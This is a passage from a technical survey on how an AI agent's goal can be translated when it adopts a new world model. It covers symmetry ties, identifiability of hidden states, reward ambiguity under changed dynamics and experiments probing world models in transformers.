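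Armstrong would ignore such reversals unless something in the person's preferences or behaviour pointed to them. He suggested that averaging over the possible extrapolations would cancel most of them out, but Filan pointed out that a value and its opposite average to zero, which would leave the agent indifferent. Armstrong replied that suddenly not valuing human life and suddenly valuing it twice as much are equally plausible departures. These do average to the original value, but only because they lie on either side of "no change", and what counts as no change is the point in dispute. Armstrong compared the difficulty to the problem of induction, and would look for a prior in simplicity, in how the rest of human values behave and in people's meta-preferences. So what counts as "natural" would have to be determined mostly by information about people, which neither model contains.

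The new model's data can narrow the choice. Armstrong describes a task in which each picture shows a digit above a copy of itself, and the label is that digit. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, although any single curve of either digit would be enough to predict the label. If the AI then sees unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it can tell that the top and bottom digits are the features that can vary separately, but not which one the label referred to. Armstrong thinks this solves most of the problem, because getting the right extrapolation onto the list of candidates is harder than choosing it from the list.

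He thinks concepts in physics often have only one plausible successor. But he gives two for temperature, the physicist's quantity (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and how hot or cold something feels. An agent that wants a warm room would have to know which one its designers meant.

### Relations between models

In *Generalised models as a category* (2021), Armstrong replaced maps with relations. A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them, called morphisms, that can be chained together. The objects here are models. A morphism is a relation $r$ between old and new environments, so one environment can correspond to several others or to none. For a set $A$ of old environments, let $r(A)$ be the set of new environments related to at least one member of $A$, and define $r^{-1}(B)$ in the same way for a set $B$ of new environments. For every $A$ and $B$, a morphism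 must satisfy

$$Q_0(A)\le Q_1(r(A)),\qquad Q_1(B)\le Q_0(r^{-1}(B)),$$

unless both sides of an inequality are undefined. Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the links between environments. The environments linked to $A$ must have at least as much probability as $A$ does, and may have more if they also have links from elsewhere. If they have none, so that $r^{-1}(r(A))=A$, the inequalities combine into $Q_0(A)\le Q_1(r(A))\le Q_0(A)$, and the two models must agree exactly.

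The post describes a refinement as a morphism that may leave some new environments without a counterpart. But any such environment with positive probability breaks the second inequality. For example, leaving the smiling "sad" picture unrelated would require 0.05 to be at most 0. An exact morphism has to relate the mismatched pictures to something, and relating each of them to both old pictures works. The old smiling picture, for instance, has probability 0.5, and the new pictures related to it have total probability $0.45+0.05+0.05=0.55$.

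Armstrong also wanted to cover models that disagree, as Newtonian and relativistic physics do. An imperfect morphism keeps the relation but relaxes the requirement that it preserve probabilities. One option is to keep only the first inequality, which ensures that no probability is lost between the old model and the new one, or only the second, which ensures that none is gained.

### The underlying model

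If two models are different views of one reality, a single model should be able to describe both. Armstrong proves that every exact morphism between finite models with fully defined probabilities has such an "underlying model". It has the features of both models, it gives positive probability only to related pairs of environments, and its probabilities add up correctly on both sides:

$$\sum_{e_1}Q_r(e_0,e_1)=Q_0(e_0),\qquad\sum_{e_0}Q_r(e_0,e_1)=Q_1(e_1).$$

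The proof starts with a distribution that has the right totals for the old model. If some new environment has too much probability, the inequalities guarantee a chain of links from it to one that has too little. Moving probability along the chain reduces the error without changing the old totals, and the error can be brought to zero. Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, considers the same construction for imperfect morphisms.

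The underlying model isn't unique. In the example, each matching picture takes 0.45 of its old counterpart's probability, which leaves 0.05 from each old picture to divide between the two mismatched pictures. If the remainder from the old smiling picture all goes to the smiling "sad" picture, the combined distribution translates by expression. If it all goes to the unsmiling "happy" picture, the distribution translates by text, and an even split gives the average. All three have the right totals, so the theorem leaves open the same choice that splintered the utility function. The Kantorovich distance used the same kind of constraints, but it also had a cost function that favoured some transport plans over others.

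Even a unique answer may be arbitrary. If the new probabilities were 0.40, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05, in the order of the table, the unsmiling "sad" picture would account for all the probability of its old counterpart. Both mismatched pictures would then have to correspond to the smiling "happy" one and receive utility 1. The frequencies of the pictures would determine the AI's utility function, although they give no information about what its designers valued.

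### Criticism of the category

In 2022, a category theorist argued that nobody had yet identified the right class of morphisms. A relation specifies only whether two environments are compatible, while the models contain probabilities, so several combined distributions can fit the same relation. The critic suggested replacing relations with joint distributions over the features of both models, from which each model's own distribution can be recovered by summing over the other's features, but admitted that this summing might not be possible when the distributions are only partly defined.

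The proposal would help with translation because a joint distribution gives the probability of each old environment given a new one, and those probabilities form a probabilistic $\phi$. But the three combined distributions in the example would give three different morphisms, and someone would still have to choose between them.

The critic was even less satisfied with imperfect morphisms. When two models disagree about the world, it is unclear what would make their environments compatible. None of Armstrong's conditions captured an ordinary Bayesian update, in which the agent learns a fact and revises its probabilities. Category theory can contribute little until someone settles what the morphisms should be. The critic hoped that a better definition would eventually lead to theorems about when a method of updating models is safe and when it must fail.

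Armstrong doesn't appear to have published a direct reply. Four months later, on AXRP, he said that the formalism might be too general and that he didn't know whether it was useful except as a thinking tool, but he found it reassuring that he could express any change of model in it. His slides for the Topos Institute list the formalism's weaknesses, including that the category makes poor use of features and doesn't incorporate improvements to $Q$.

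Neglecting features matters for translation. The two old pictures have equal probability, so swapping them is an automorphism of the old model. The swap reverses the goal, as the reflection of the mirrored corridor does, and the two inequalities do not rule it out.

### Linear ontology translation

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses features to try to infer a person's values from feedback on an AI's behaviour, even when the person misunderstands some of what the AI did. A trajectory $\xi$ is a sequence of states and actions, and $\lambda_0(\xi)$ is a list of numbers for how strongly each of the person's features is present in it. The trajectory's return, or total value, is a weighted sum of these features, $G(\xi)=w\cdot\lambda_0(\xi)$, where the weights $w$ are unknown.

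Let $\lambda_1(\xi)$ list the features in another model, such as the AI's. A linear ontology translation is a matrix $\Psi$ for which

$$\Psi\lambda_1(\xi)=\lambda_0(\xi)\quad\text{for every trajectory }\xi.$$

A matrix $\Psi$ that translates the AI's features into the person's exists exactly when each of the person's features is a weighted sum of the AI's features, with the same weights for every trajectory. Suppose the AI has two features, which record whether a picture shows a smile and whether it contains the word "happy" (1 if so, 0 if not). If the person's only feature is the smile, $\Psi=(1\;\;0)$ works. If it is "smiling and labelled happy", the AI's features still determine it completely, but no $\Psi$ works for all four combinations of smile and word. $\Psi$ would have to give 0 for a smile alone and 0 for the word alone, so by linearity it would give 0 for both together instead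 of 1.

When $\Psi$ exists, $G(\xi)=w\cdot\Psi\lambda_1(\xi)=(\Psi^{\mathsf T}w)\cdot\lambda_1(\xi)$, so the weights $\Psi^{\mathsf T}w$ on the AI's features reproduce the person's returns exactly. This is again a pullback, applied to whole trajectories.

To find those weights from feedback, Lang and Forré also model what the person believes. When the person sees an observation $o$, they believe, perhaps wrongly, that features are present to the degrees $\epsilon_0(o)$, and they give the feedback $w\cdot\epsilon_0(o)$. The AI's model needs its own version of these beliefs, $\epsilon_1(o)$, which the translation must map to the person's beliefs, so that $\Psi\epsilon_1(o)=\epsilon_0(o)$. Lang and Forré prove that if such a $\Psi$ exists and the AI's model is "complete", any weights on the AI's features that reproduce the feedback also give the correct returns, even if nobody knows $\Psi$.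 A model is complete if no change to the weights can alter the returns while leaving the feedback the same, which is guaranteed when every $\lambda_1(\xi)$ is a weighted sum of the belief vectors $\epsilon_1(o)$.

In the picture example, a person who sees and correctly understands only the matching pictures has the belief vectors $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Adding 1 to the weight on smiles and subtracting 1 from the weight on text doesn't change the feedback, so the returns for mismatched pictures remain ambiguous. If the person also judges one smiling "sad" picture correctly, this adds the vector $(1,0)$, which makes the model complete. If the feedback is 1 for both that picture and the smiling "happy" one, the weights must be 1 for the smile and 0 for the text.

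The theorem can also apply when the evaluator makes mistakes. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code, and the feedback is compatible with a return function that rewards such flaws. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator notices the flaw removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misjudges the original piece. This works only if the AI's model correctly records what the evaluator believed about each piece.

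Knowledge of symmetries can have the same effect as extra feedback. In another example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid to press a button, and the evaluator sees the scene only from one side, so some mirror-image situations look identical. A reward of 1 for pressing the button in one situation and −1 for pressing it in its mirror image therefore cancels out in the feedback. If the designers know that the evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation, they can rule out such rewards, and the feedback then determines the returns.

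In practice, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a large neural network as the AI's features. They expect a linear translation because sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break a network's activations into simpler components, have found many features that people can interpret. But the translation must be exact, so the network would have to represent every feature the person cares about, including ones the person can't assess, such as whether a difficult proof is correct. The most speculative step is to model the person's mistaken beliefs in the same features. They propose prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training, but they haven't tested either idea.

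## Why several translations can fit equally well

In the mirrored corridor, two maps matched the models perfectly but sent the agent to opposite ends. Such ties are unavoidable if the old model has a symmetry that the goal lacks and the method uses only structure, which is de Blanc's first requirement. Ties also occur without symmetry, because models with quite different hidden states can predict the same observations.

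### The automorphism argument

Let $S(\phi,M_1,M_0)$ be the score that a criterion gives to a map $\phi$ from the new model $M_1$ to the old model $M_0$. The criterion looks only at structure if renaming the old states makes no difference, provided that $\phi$ adopts the new names too. For every renaming $\pi$, then,

$$S(\pi\phi,\,M_1,\,\pi M_0)=S(\phi,\,M_1,\,M_0),$$

where $\pi M_0$ is the old model under the new names. Now let the renaming be an automorphism $\sigma$ of the old model. An automorphism leaves every matrix unchanged, so $\sigma M_0=M_0$, and the equation becomes

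$$S(\sigma\phi,\,M_1,\,M_0)=S(\phi,\,M_1,\,M_0).$$

The criterion therefore cannot choose between the pullbacks $U\circ\phi$ and $U\circ\sigma\circ\phi$.

De Blanc's criterion also uses a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, so we replace $\phi$ with $\sigma\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ with $\phi^{-1}\sigma^{-1}$. The simulated transitions $\phi^{-1}\sigma^{-1}T_0^x\sigma\phi$ don't change, because $\sigma$ commutes with each $T_0^x$. The translated readings don't change either, because $A_0\sigma=A_0$. In the other two terms, $\sigma$ reorders both matrices in the same way, which doesn't change the KL divergence between them.

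The tie is harmless if the utility function gives the same value to states that $\sigma$ exchanges. Otherwise the agent has several goals to choose from. If $\phi$ reaches every old state, the number of goals equals the number of automorphisms divided by the number that leave $U$ unchanged. For two isomorphic models, these are all the goals that an isomorphism can produce, because composing the inverse of one isomorphism with another always gives an automorphism.

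### A ring of four cells

Suppose an agent lives on a ring of four cells, numbered clockwise. It can step clockwise or anticlockwise, its sensor always gives the same reading, and its utility function is $(1,0,0,0)$. The new model is an exact copy of the old one.

An automorphism must commute with a clockwise step, so once we know where it sends cell 1, we know where it sends the rest. The only automorphisms are therefore the four rotations. A reflection would swap the two actions, which is not allowed because de Blanc's motor alphabet is fixed. All four maps score zero, the best possible score, and each puts the utility of 1 in a different cell. If the agent averages the four translations, every cell gets a utility of 0.25, so the agent has no reason to prefer one cell to another.

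Combining the translations in a cleverer way would not help. Suppose a method depends only on structure and returns a single utility function $V$ for the new ring. Rotating the new ring leaves the method's inputs unchanged, so it must leave $V$ unchanged too. But a rotation can move any cell to any other, so $V$ must assign every cell the same utility. De Blanc's hill-climbing avoids this result only because it starts from random values, so those values determine the agent's goal.

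Averaging the maps instead of the utilities gives the same flat pullback, but under de Blanc's criterion the averaged maps score worse than any of the four definite answers, even though they represent the uncertainty about which answer is right. If both maps spread every cell evenly over the ring, each of the 16 transition columns adds a penalty of $\ln 4$, for a total of about 22.2 nats.

For some goals the agent doesn't have to choose between translations. If its designers only wanted it to visit the special cell once, it could walk all the way round and satisfy all four translations.

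### Breaking the tie

One landmark is enough to remove the ambiguity, even if it isn't in the goal cell. If the sensor gives a distinctive reading in cell 3, an automorphism has to leave cell 3 where it is, and the only rotation that does so is the one that moves nothing. Two identical landmarks in opposite cells would still allow the half-turn, leaving two possible goals.

A faint landmark makes the right translation score only slightly better than the wrong ones. Suppose a bell rings with probability 0.6 in cell 3 and 0.5 elsewhere. A wrong rotation then misplaces the bell in both directions of the criterion, which worsens the score by a total of about 0.08 nats. In the corridor example, hill-climbing missed the best score by about 0.09, so an error of that size could hide the difference between the right goal and a wrong one.

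A shared belief about the agent's position can also single out one map. Suppose an engineer puts the robot down at a known point and records it as cell 1 in the old model and cell 3 in the new one. If $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the agent's probability distributions over the old and new cells, a good map should satisfy $\phi b_1=b_0$, and only one rotation does. The belief doesn't have to be certain; 70% for one cell and 10% for each of the others is enough. But the agent could not have formed such a belief on this ring by itself. If it starts with equal probabilities, they stay equal because its sensor reading never changes. De Blanc's criterion has no term for beliefs, so a designer would have to add one.

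### Merging states can erase the goal

An agent might try to avoid the choice by merging states that behave alike. Let $q$ send each state to its bisimulation class. The utility function $U$ carries over to the merged model if $U=\bar U\circ q$ for some function $\bar U$ on classes. Such a $\bar U$ exists exactly when $U$ has the same value at every state in a class, and $\bar U$ then assigns that value to the class.

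If states are labelled with sensor readings, all four cells of the ring are bisimilar. The merged model therefore has only one state, and $(1,0,0,0)$ has no counterpart in it. Labelling states with rewards, as Ferns and colleagues do, would distinguish the old ring's four cells, because each is a different clockwise distance from the reward. But the new ring has no rewards yet.

Merging bisimilar states can also erase distinctions that symmetry preserves. States that an automorphism swaps are always bisimilar, but two states can be bisimilar without any automorphism swapping them. In the room with the stuck thermometer, cold and warm are bisimilar, yet no automorphism swaps them, because heating can turn a cold room warm but never turns a warm one cold. A method that compares transitions could still tell them apart, whereas a method that first merges bisimilar states could not.

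### The same predictions from different hidden states

The stuck thermometer is an extreme case, but hidden states can remain ambiguous even when the observations carry a lot of information. Consider a lamp that alternates between white and a colour, which is either red or blue. Each colour repeats the previous one with probability 0.7. Two models explain this equally well:

- In the last-colour model, the hidden state during white records the colour that came before. The next colour matches it with probability 0.7.
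- In the next-colour model, the lamp chooses the next colour as it turns white, repeating the old colour with probability 0.7. The hidden state during white records the choice, and the lamp then carries it out without fail.

Both models have four hidden states and give every sequence the same probability. A continuum of models lies between them. For example, the state after red could be "white-red" with probability 0.75, and the colour after "white-red" could be red with probability 0.9. Red then follows red with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$, as before.

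Suppose the agent holds the last-colour model and values white periods that follow red. It then adopts the next-colour model, which has a state for white periods that come before red. A map that matches what follows each state sends this new state wholly to the old white-after-red state, because that old state comes closest to predicting red with certainty. A map that matches what came before each state gives the new state only a 0.7 probability of being the old one. The new state's utility is therefore 1 under the first map and 0.7 under the second. The second value is the right one for a goal about the past, but the two models' predictions don't show that the goal is about the past.

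Statisticians have studied examples like the lamp since the 1950s. In *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, Blackwell and Koopmans (1957) considered a four-state chain whose observer sees only which of two pairs the current state belongs to. They showed that, under some conditions, the probabilities of eight strings, each at most four symbols long, determine the whole observed process. A four-state transition matrix has twelve free entries, so fixing these eight probabilities generally leaves a four-parameter family of matrices that no observation can distinguish.

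*Identifiability of hidden Markov information sources and their minimum degrees of freedom* (Ito, Amari and Kobayashi, 1992) uses linear algebra to determine when two such chains generate the same process. One way to construct an equivalent chain starts with an invertible matrix $X$ whose columns sum to one and which mixes only states with the same reading. Replacing the transition matrix $T$ with $X^{-1}TX$, and adjusting the starting distribution to match, leaves the probability of every string unchanged. The result is a legitimate model as long as it has no negative probabilities. For the lamp, an $X$ that mixes the two white states turns the last-colour model into the next-colour one.

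### When observations determine the hidden states

The ambiguity disappears if the lamp is slightly brighter in one of its white states. Brightness would correlate with the previous colour in the last-colour model and with the next colour in the next-colour model, so enough data would show which model fits.

This works because brightness provides a third view of the hidden state, alongside the past and the future. Once we fix the current hidden state, the three views are independent. For each present reading $z$, let $P_z$ be the table of joint probabilities of past and future observations. It factorises as

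$$P_z=F D_z G,$$

where the columns of $F$ give the distribution of the past for each hidden state, the rows of $G$ give the distribution of the future, and the diagonal matrix $D_z$ gives the probability of being in each hidden state and reading $z$. With only one table, we can insert a matrix and its inverse between the factors and get a different explanation of the same data. The lamp's two models differ in exactly this way. With two readings $z$ and $w$ and invertible tables,

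$$P_zP_w^{-1}=F\,D_zD_w^{-1}F^{-1},$$

so the columns of $F$ are eigenvectors of a matrix we can calculate from observations. If the eigenvalues are all different, the columns are unique apart from their order.

*Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014) gives a more general result, which is a special case of a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. The hidden classes are identifiable up to relabelling if every class has positive probability, two of the views have linearly independent distributions across classes, and the third view has a different distribution for each class. When the third view is the present reading, the last condition also rules out ties from symmetry, because an automorphism can exchange only states with identical readings.

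Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, apply Kruskal's theorem to hidden Markov models by grouping observations into past, present and future. They prove that a model with $r$ hidden states and $\kappa$ possible readings is generically identifiable, up to relabelling, from $2k+1$ consecutive observations if

$$\binom{k+\kappa-1}{\kappa-1}\ge r.$$

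"Generically" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model with randomly chosen probabilities would almost never be an exception. A sensor with more possible readings shortens the sequences the agent needs to compare. For ten hidden states, the formula requires 19 consecutive observations if the sensor has two readings, five if it has four, and three if it has ten.

Petrie had proved generic identifiability about forty years earlier, assuming the whole distribution is known. Allman and colleagues report that his conditions include an invertible transition matrix, a nonzero probability for every reading in every state, and at least one state in which no two readings have the same probability.

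These theorems are less reassuring for hand-built models, where zeros and repeated columns are common. De Blanc's corridor violates Petrie's condition on readings because its sensor is never wrong. Its interior cells also have identical readings, as do the lamp's white states and all the cells of the ring. The theorems also assume a known number of hidden states, but an agent's new model often has more than its old one. Even when the theorems apply, they show only that two models of the right size learned from the same unlimited data will be isomorphic. The isomorphism could still pair empty with cold, as it did for the agent whose sensor wire ran to a water tank.

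### Continuous hidden quantities

Continuous models allow even more translations that fit equally well. Suppose a model explains camera images by the temperature $z_1$ and humidity $z_2$ of a greenhouse, which it treats as independent and rescales to standard normal distributions. Rotating the pair $(z_1,z_2)$ by any angle gives two more independent standard normal quantities. A second model can use these instead, undo the rotation before generating an image, and predict the same images. If the rotation is 45 degrees, each of the second model's hidden quantities mixes temperature and humidity equally, up to sign.

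The mixing needn't be linear, since the angle of rotation can vary smoothly with the distance from the origin without changing the distribution. The quantities needn't be normally distributed either. We can stretch any two independent continuous quantities until each is normal, rotate the pair, and then reverse the stretching. The new quantities are also independent, so independence alone can't identify temperature.

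If every image determines the hidden quantities in both models, a translation that matches images has only one answer, because the agent can find the old temperature and humidity that would produce the same image. But a method that pairs hidden quantities by their statistical role has a continuum of equally good answers. Designers face the same problem when they attach a goal to the first coordinate of a learned model because they believe it represents temperature.

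Extra information about the circumstances can remove most of the freedom. Suppose each image comes with a season. In spring both quantities have variance 1, but in summer the variance of temperature rises to 4. A smooth, invertible translation that preserves both seasons' distributions must also preserve the ratio of their densities,

$$\frac{p_{\text{summer}}(z_1,z_2)}{p_{\text{spring}}(z_1,z_2)}=\tfrac12\,e^{3z_1^2/8}.$$

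The ratio depends only on the size of $z_1$, so the translation can at most change the sign of temperature. For any fixed temperature, it must then map the normal distribution of humidity onto itself, and the only smooth, invertible maps that do so keep humidity unchanged or reverse its sign. This leaves four possible translations instead of a continuum. Two of them swap hot and cold, so the agent still needs something like a landmark to determine which direction is warmer.

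### Rewards that diverge under new dynamics

In the cases so far, the old utility function was known. If an agent instead learned its goal from demonstrations or other data, several goals may fit that data equally well but lead to different behavior when the dynamics change, even if the states stay the same.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies rewards $R(s,a,s')$ that can depend on the state an action leads to. Two such functions differ by "S′-redistribution" if they give the same expected reward for every state and action. The long-run value of any action under any policy is then the same for both functions, so no amount of optimal behaviour can distinguish them.

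In the cold-and-warm room, heating a cold room works with probability 0.8. Here are four reward functions for that action, with their expected values under the old heater and under a better one that works with probability 0.9:

| Reward if the room warms | Reward if it stays cold | Expected reward, old heater | Expected reward, new heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
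| 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| −20.8 | 87.2 | 0.8 | −10 |

An agent with the first reward function should welcome the new heater, while an agent with the last would now regard heating as a disaster. No demonstration with the old heater could have revealed this difference.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen with any chosen expected reward, for every state-action pair whose dynamics have changed. The reward function must satisfy one linear equation for the old dynamics and another for the new. Two different probability distributions are linearly independent, so the equations always have a solution.

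The theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards, and a small change in dynamics can change the expected reward greatly only if the rewards are enormous. If the heater's success rate rises by $\varepsilon$, the expected reward changes by $\varepsilon$ times the difference between the two outcomes' rewards. If designers know that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward with the new heater must be between 0.775 and 0.9, which is a tolerable uncertainty.

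Some ambiguity is harmless whatever the dynamics. In potential shaping, a designer adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for some function $\Phi$ on states. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recalls, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities. When the reward is pulled back through a map $\phi$ that sends each new state to a single old one, the added term becomes $\gamma\Phi(\phi(s'))-\Phi(\phi(s))$, which is potential shaping in the new model.

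Redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the current state, or on the current state and action. De Blanc's utility functions are of this kind, so the problem doesn't arise if someone specifies them directly. Rewriting a reward for transitions as a utility function on states usually requires extra states, such as "cold after a failed attempt at heating". Skalse and colleagues point out that the data may not cover such states, in which case the assumption that the reward has this restricted form needs some other justification.

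Better data can help to determine the rewards. If evaluators compare short clips of behaviour, and are more likely to make mistakes when the clips are close in value, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that is possible under the old dynamics, including whether the evaluators prefer successful heating to failed heating. But the comparisons would not determine the reward for a transition that only the new model allows, such as a warm room turning cold when the agent heats it.

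Data from several environments can also remove the ambiguity. If the agent knew that the correct expected reward was 0.8 with one heater and 0.9 with the other, the only solution would be 1 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one. But an agent that has just changed its model usually has evidence about its goal only from before the change.

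## When the best available translation is useless or none exists

Symmetry can leave an agent unable to choose between several good translations, but an agent can also have no good translation at all. The best map may match every prediction and still fail to preserve the goal, or it may connect two models that have nothing relevant in common. If the new model corrects mistakes in the old one, there may be no exact map.

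### A coin with one state

Suppose the old model of a coin has two hidden states, heads-up and tails-up. The sensor always reads the side correctly, and each toss leads to either state with probability 0.5. The new model has a single state, in which the sensor reads heads or tails with probability 0.5 each. Both models give every sequence of $n$ tosses the probability $1/2^n$, so no sequence of tosses could be evidence for one model over the other.

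The agent values heads-up at 1 and tails-up at 0. The best map splits the single new state evenly between the two old ones, so the pullback is 0.5 however the coin lands. De Blanc's criterion gives this map a total penalty of $2\ln2$, or about 1.39 nats, all of it because the new model can't reproduce the certainty of the old states' readings. The corridor maps had a much higher penalty, 6.88 nats, but they preserved the goal.

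In this version the agent loses little, because it could never influence the coin. But suppose it can drop a cup over the coin, after which the sensor only reads "covered", and it wants the covered coin to be heads-up. The old model now has two covered states and the new model has one, but both still predict the same sequences of readings. Using the old model, the agent waits for heads, drops the cup and gets a utility of 1. In the new model the covered state has a utility of 0.5 whatever the last reading was, so the agent has no reason to wait for heads.

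### Unrelated models

A search for the best map returns a map even when it should return none. Suppose an agent believes a ghost visits a house, and that the floorboards creak on 80% of nights when the ghost is there and 20% of other nights. The agent's job is to keep the ghost away, so utility is 1 on nights without the ghost and 0 on nights with it. The agent then adopts a model with no ghost, in which the floorboards creak on 70% of windy nights and 30% of calm ones.

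Matching the readings translates a windy night into a mixture of five-sixths ghost and one-sixth no ghost, since $\frac56\times0.8+\frac16\times0.2=0.7$. A calm night gets the reverse mixture. The pullback is therefore about 0.17 for windy nights and 0.83 for calm ones, so the agent starts putting up windbreaks. This is a good translation if the owners only wanted a quiet house, but if they were afraid of ghosts, the agent has nothing left to do, even though the probabilities are the same in both cases.

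A designer could add a state to the old model that means "none of these", but would then have to decide what utility to give it and how badly a new state must match the other old states before being mapped to it.

### The argument from error

De Blanc expects the old and new models to be similar because both describe the same reality. But the reason for changing models counts against an exact match:

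1. The agent adopts the new model because it predicts better.
2. If a map matched the two models exactly, they would make the same predictions, including the old model's mistakes.
3. So no exact map exists, and the agent has to accept some mismatches.
4. The predictions alone don't show which mismatches matter to the goal, so someone has to decide.

The first premise is often true, but an agent might also prefer a new model because it is simpler or quicker to use. In that case the two models could make identical predictions, and an exact map between them could exist. The new model might also agree with the old one wherever the old one applied, and add only situations that the old one left out.

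The second premise depends on what counts as exact. If $\phi$ sends each new state to a single old one, the equations $T_0^x\phi=\phi T_1^x$ and $A_0\phi=A_1$ guarantee that both models give every sequence of observations the same probability. A map that mixes old states can satisfy both equations without that guarantee. Suppose a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed in the old model, so that every toss repeats the last, and is an ordinary fair coin in the new one. A map that splits evenly between the two old states satisfies both equations, yet the probability of heads followed by tails is 0 in the old model and 0.25 in the new one. The new model corrects a mistake and still matches the old one exactly in this weaker sense, but only through a map that loses any preference between the two old states.

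Only the last step has practical consequences. The four-cell model was wrong about the corridor's length, so a translation can preserve a cell's distance from the left end or from the right end, but not both. De Blanc's equal weights settle this regardless of the goal.

### Matching only where the old model was accurate

An obvious reply is that the map needn't reproduce the old model's mistakes, because the agent could match the two models only in situations where the old one predicted well.

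In the corridor, the old four-cell model is accurate for an agent that stays within two steps of the left end. Matching only those situations sends new cells 1, 2 and 3 to old cells 1, 2 and 3. The old model is equally accurate within two steps of the right end, where matching sends new cells 5, 4 and 3 to old cells 4, 3 and 2. Both partial maps match without error, but they send the new middle cell to different old cells. If utility rises along the old corridor as $(0,1,2,3)$, the middle cell is worth 2 under the left-end map and 1 under the right-end map.

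The reply also leaves open what to do where the old model failed, which may be where the new decisions arise. In Stuart Armstrong's 2011 example, an agent that maximises pleasure over time switches from Newtonian physics to relativity, where moving clocks run slow. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of the Earth around the sun, a traveller's clock and a stationary one differ by about five parts in a billion, so either clock matches the old concept of time very well in everyday conditions. At 80% of the speed of light, a traveller ages 60 years while 100 years pass at home. An agent that counts travellers' time might forbid people to move, while one that counts time at home might accelerate happy people to make their happiness last longer.

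Restricting the match still helps, because it stops the old model's known errors from distorting the map elsewhere. But someone has to choose an accuracy threshold. The test can also only use observations, so a model that is wrong about a hidden state can pass it indefinitely, as in the stuck thermometer example.

### Good prediction without matching states

De Blanc hopes that good models of the same world will resemble each other. Some evidence on this comes from experiments that test whether a neural network that learns to predict a simple world also learns to represent that world's states.

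Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The training routes were shortest paths, slightly perturbed shortest paths or random walks through a map of 4,580 intersections. A compression test took two routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination, and checked whether the network allowed the same onward directions after both. A distinction test checked whether it could find directions that are legal from one state but not from another. All scores are out of 1:

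| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 1% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Perturbed shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The probe is a linear readout of the network's activations, so it is a kind of translation map from the network's states to intersections. It was usually right about where the taxi was, but the network's later predictions were often inconsistent with that location. At least 96% of the routes were valid without detours, but a 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn made many of the routes from the networks trained on shortest paths invalid.

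Vafa and colleagues also describe a predictor that needs almost no structure. In their version of Connect Four, players keep dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a predictor that always gives every column a probability of one seventh predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It has only one state, so any goal about the board translated into it would give every position the same value, as with the new model of the coin. They prove that perfect next-move prediction would recover exactly the legal sequences, but near-perfect prediction gives no such guarantee.

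A later experiment, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to translating a utility function. The researchers gave each state of a known world a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few labelled examples, and checked how it labelled other histories. Each labelling is in effect a small utility function. One world was a line of five positions, much like de Blanc's longer corridor. The transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 for giving the same label to histories that end in the same position, and 0.68 for separating different positions (1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative). An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, networks tended to treat different boards as the same when they allowed the same next moves, which would erase any goal that depends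 on the difference.

They also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. When they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers on five samples of solar systems implied five different laws, none of them Newton's. Three of the laws left out distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to the experiment's division of each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, which hid that neighbouring bins are close in space. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training. A transformer that saw only the last two positions then encoded the forces almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. One that saw 100 positions encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but encoded the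 forces less well, at about 0.9. The 100-position model was also the better predictor, so an agent that switched to it for its accuracy would find a goal about forces harder to locate. The agent could still recover the goal by calculating the force from the planet's position, but a linear map would no longer be enough.

The training method can matter as much as the data. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built worlds of 1,024 states whose actions obey a rule, such as "right undoes left". They withheld 5% of the transitions, all of which followed from the rule and the rest of the data. Networks trained to predict each next state learned the transitions they saw but did no better than chance on the withheld ones. Hiding the intermediate states of the same paths during training raised accuracy on the withheld transitions to an average of 96% for three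 kinds of rule. Hiding states didn't help with rules about repetition, such as "four left turns bring you back". Accuracy also fell to 49% for transitions that took two rounds of inference to derive, although training on longer paths raised this to 95%.

*A Close Look at World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) found that language models trained on plans encoded some facts about the current state but not others, and that training on random walks generally helped. Some models' activations separated valid from invalid actions even when their output probabilities did not. However, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes may wrongly suggest a sound world model.

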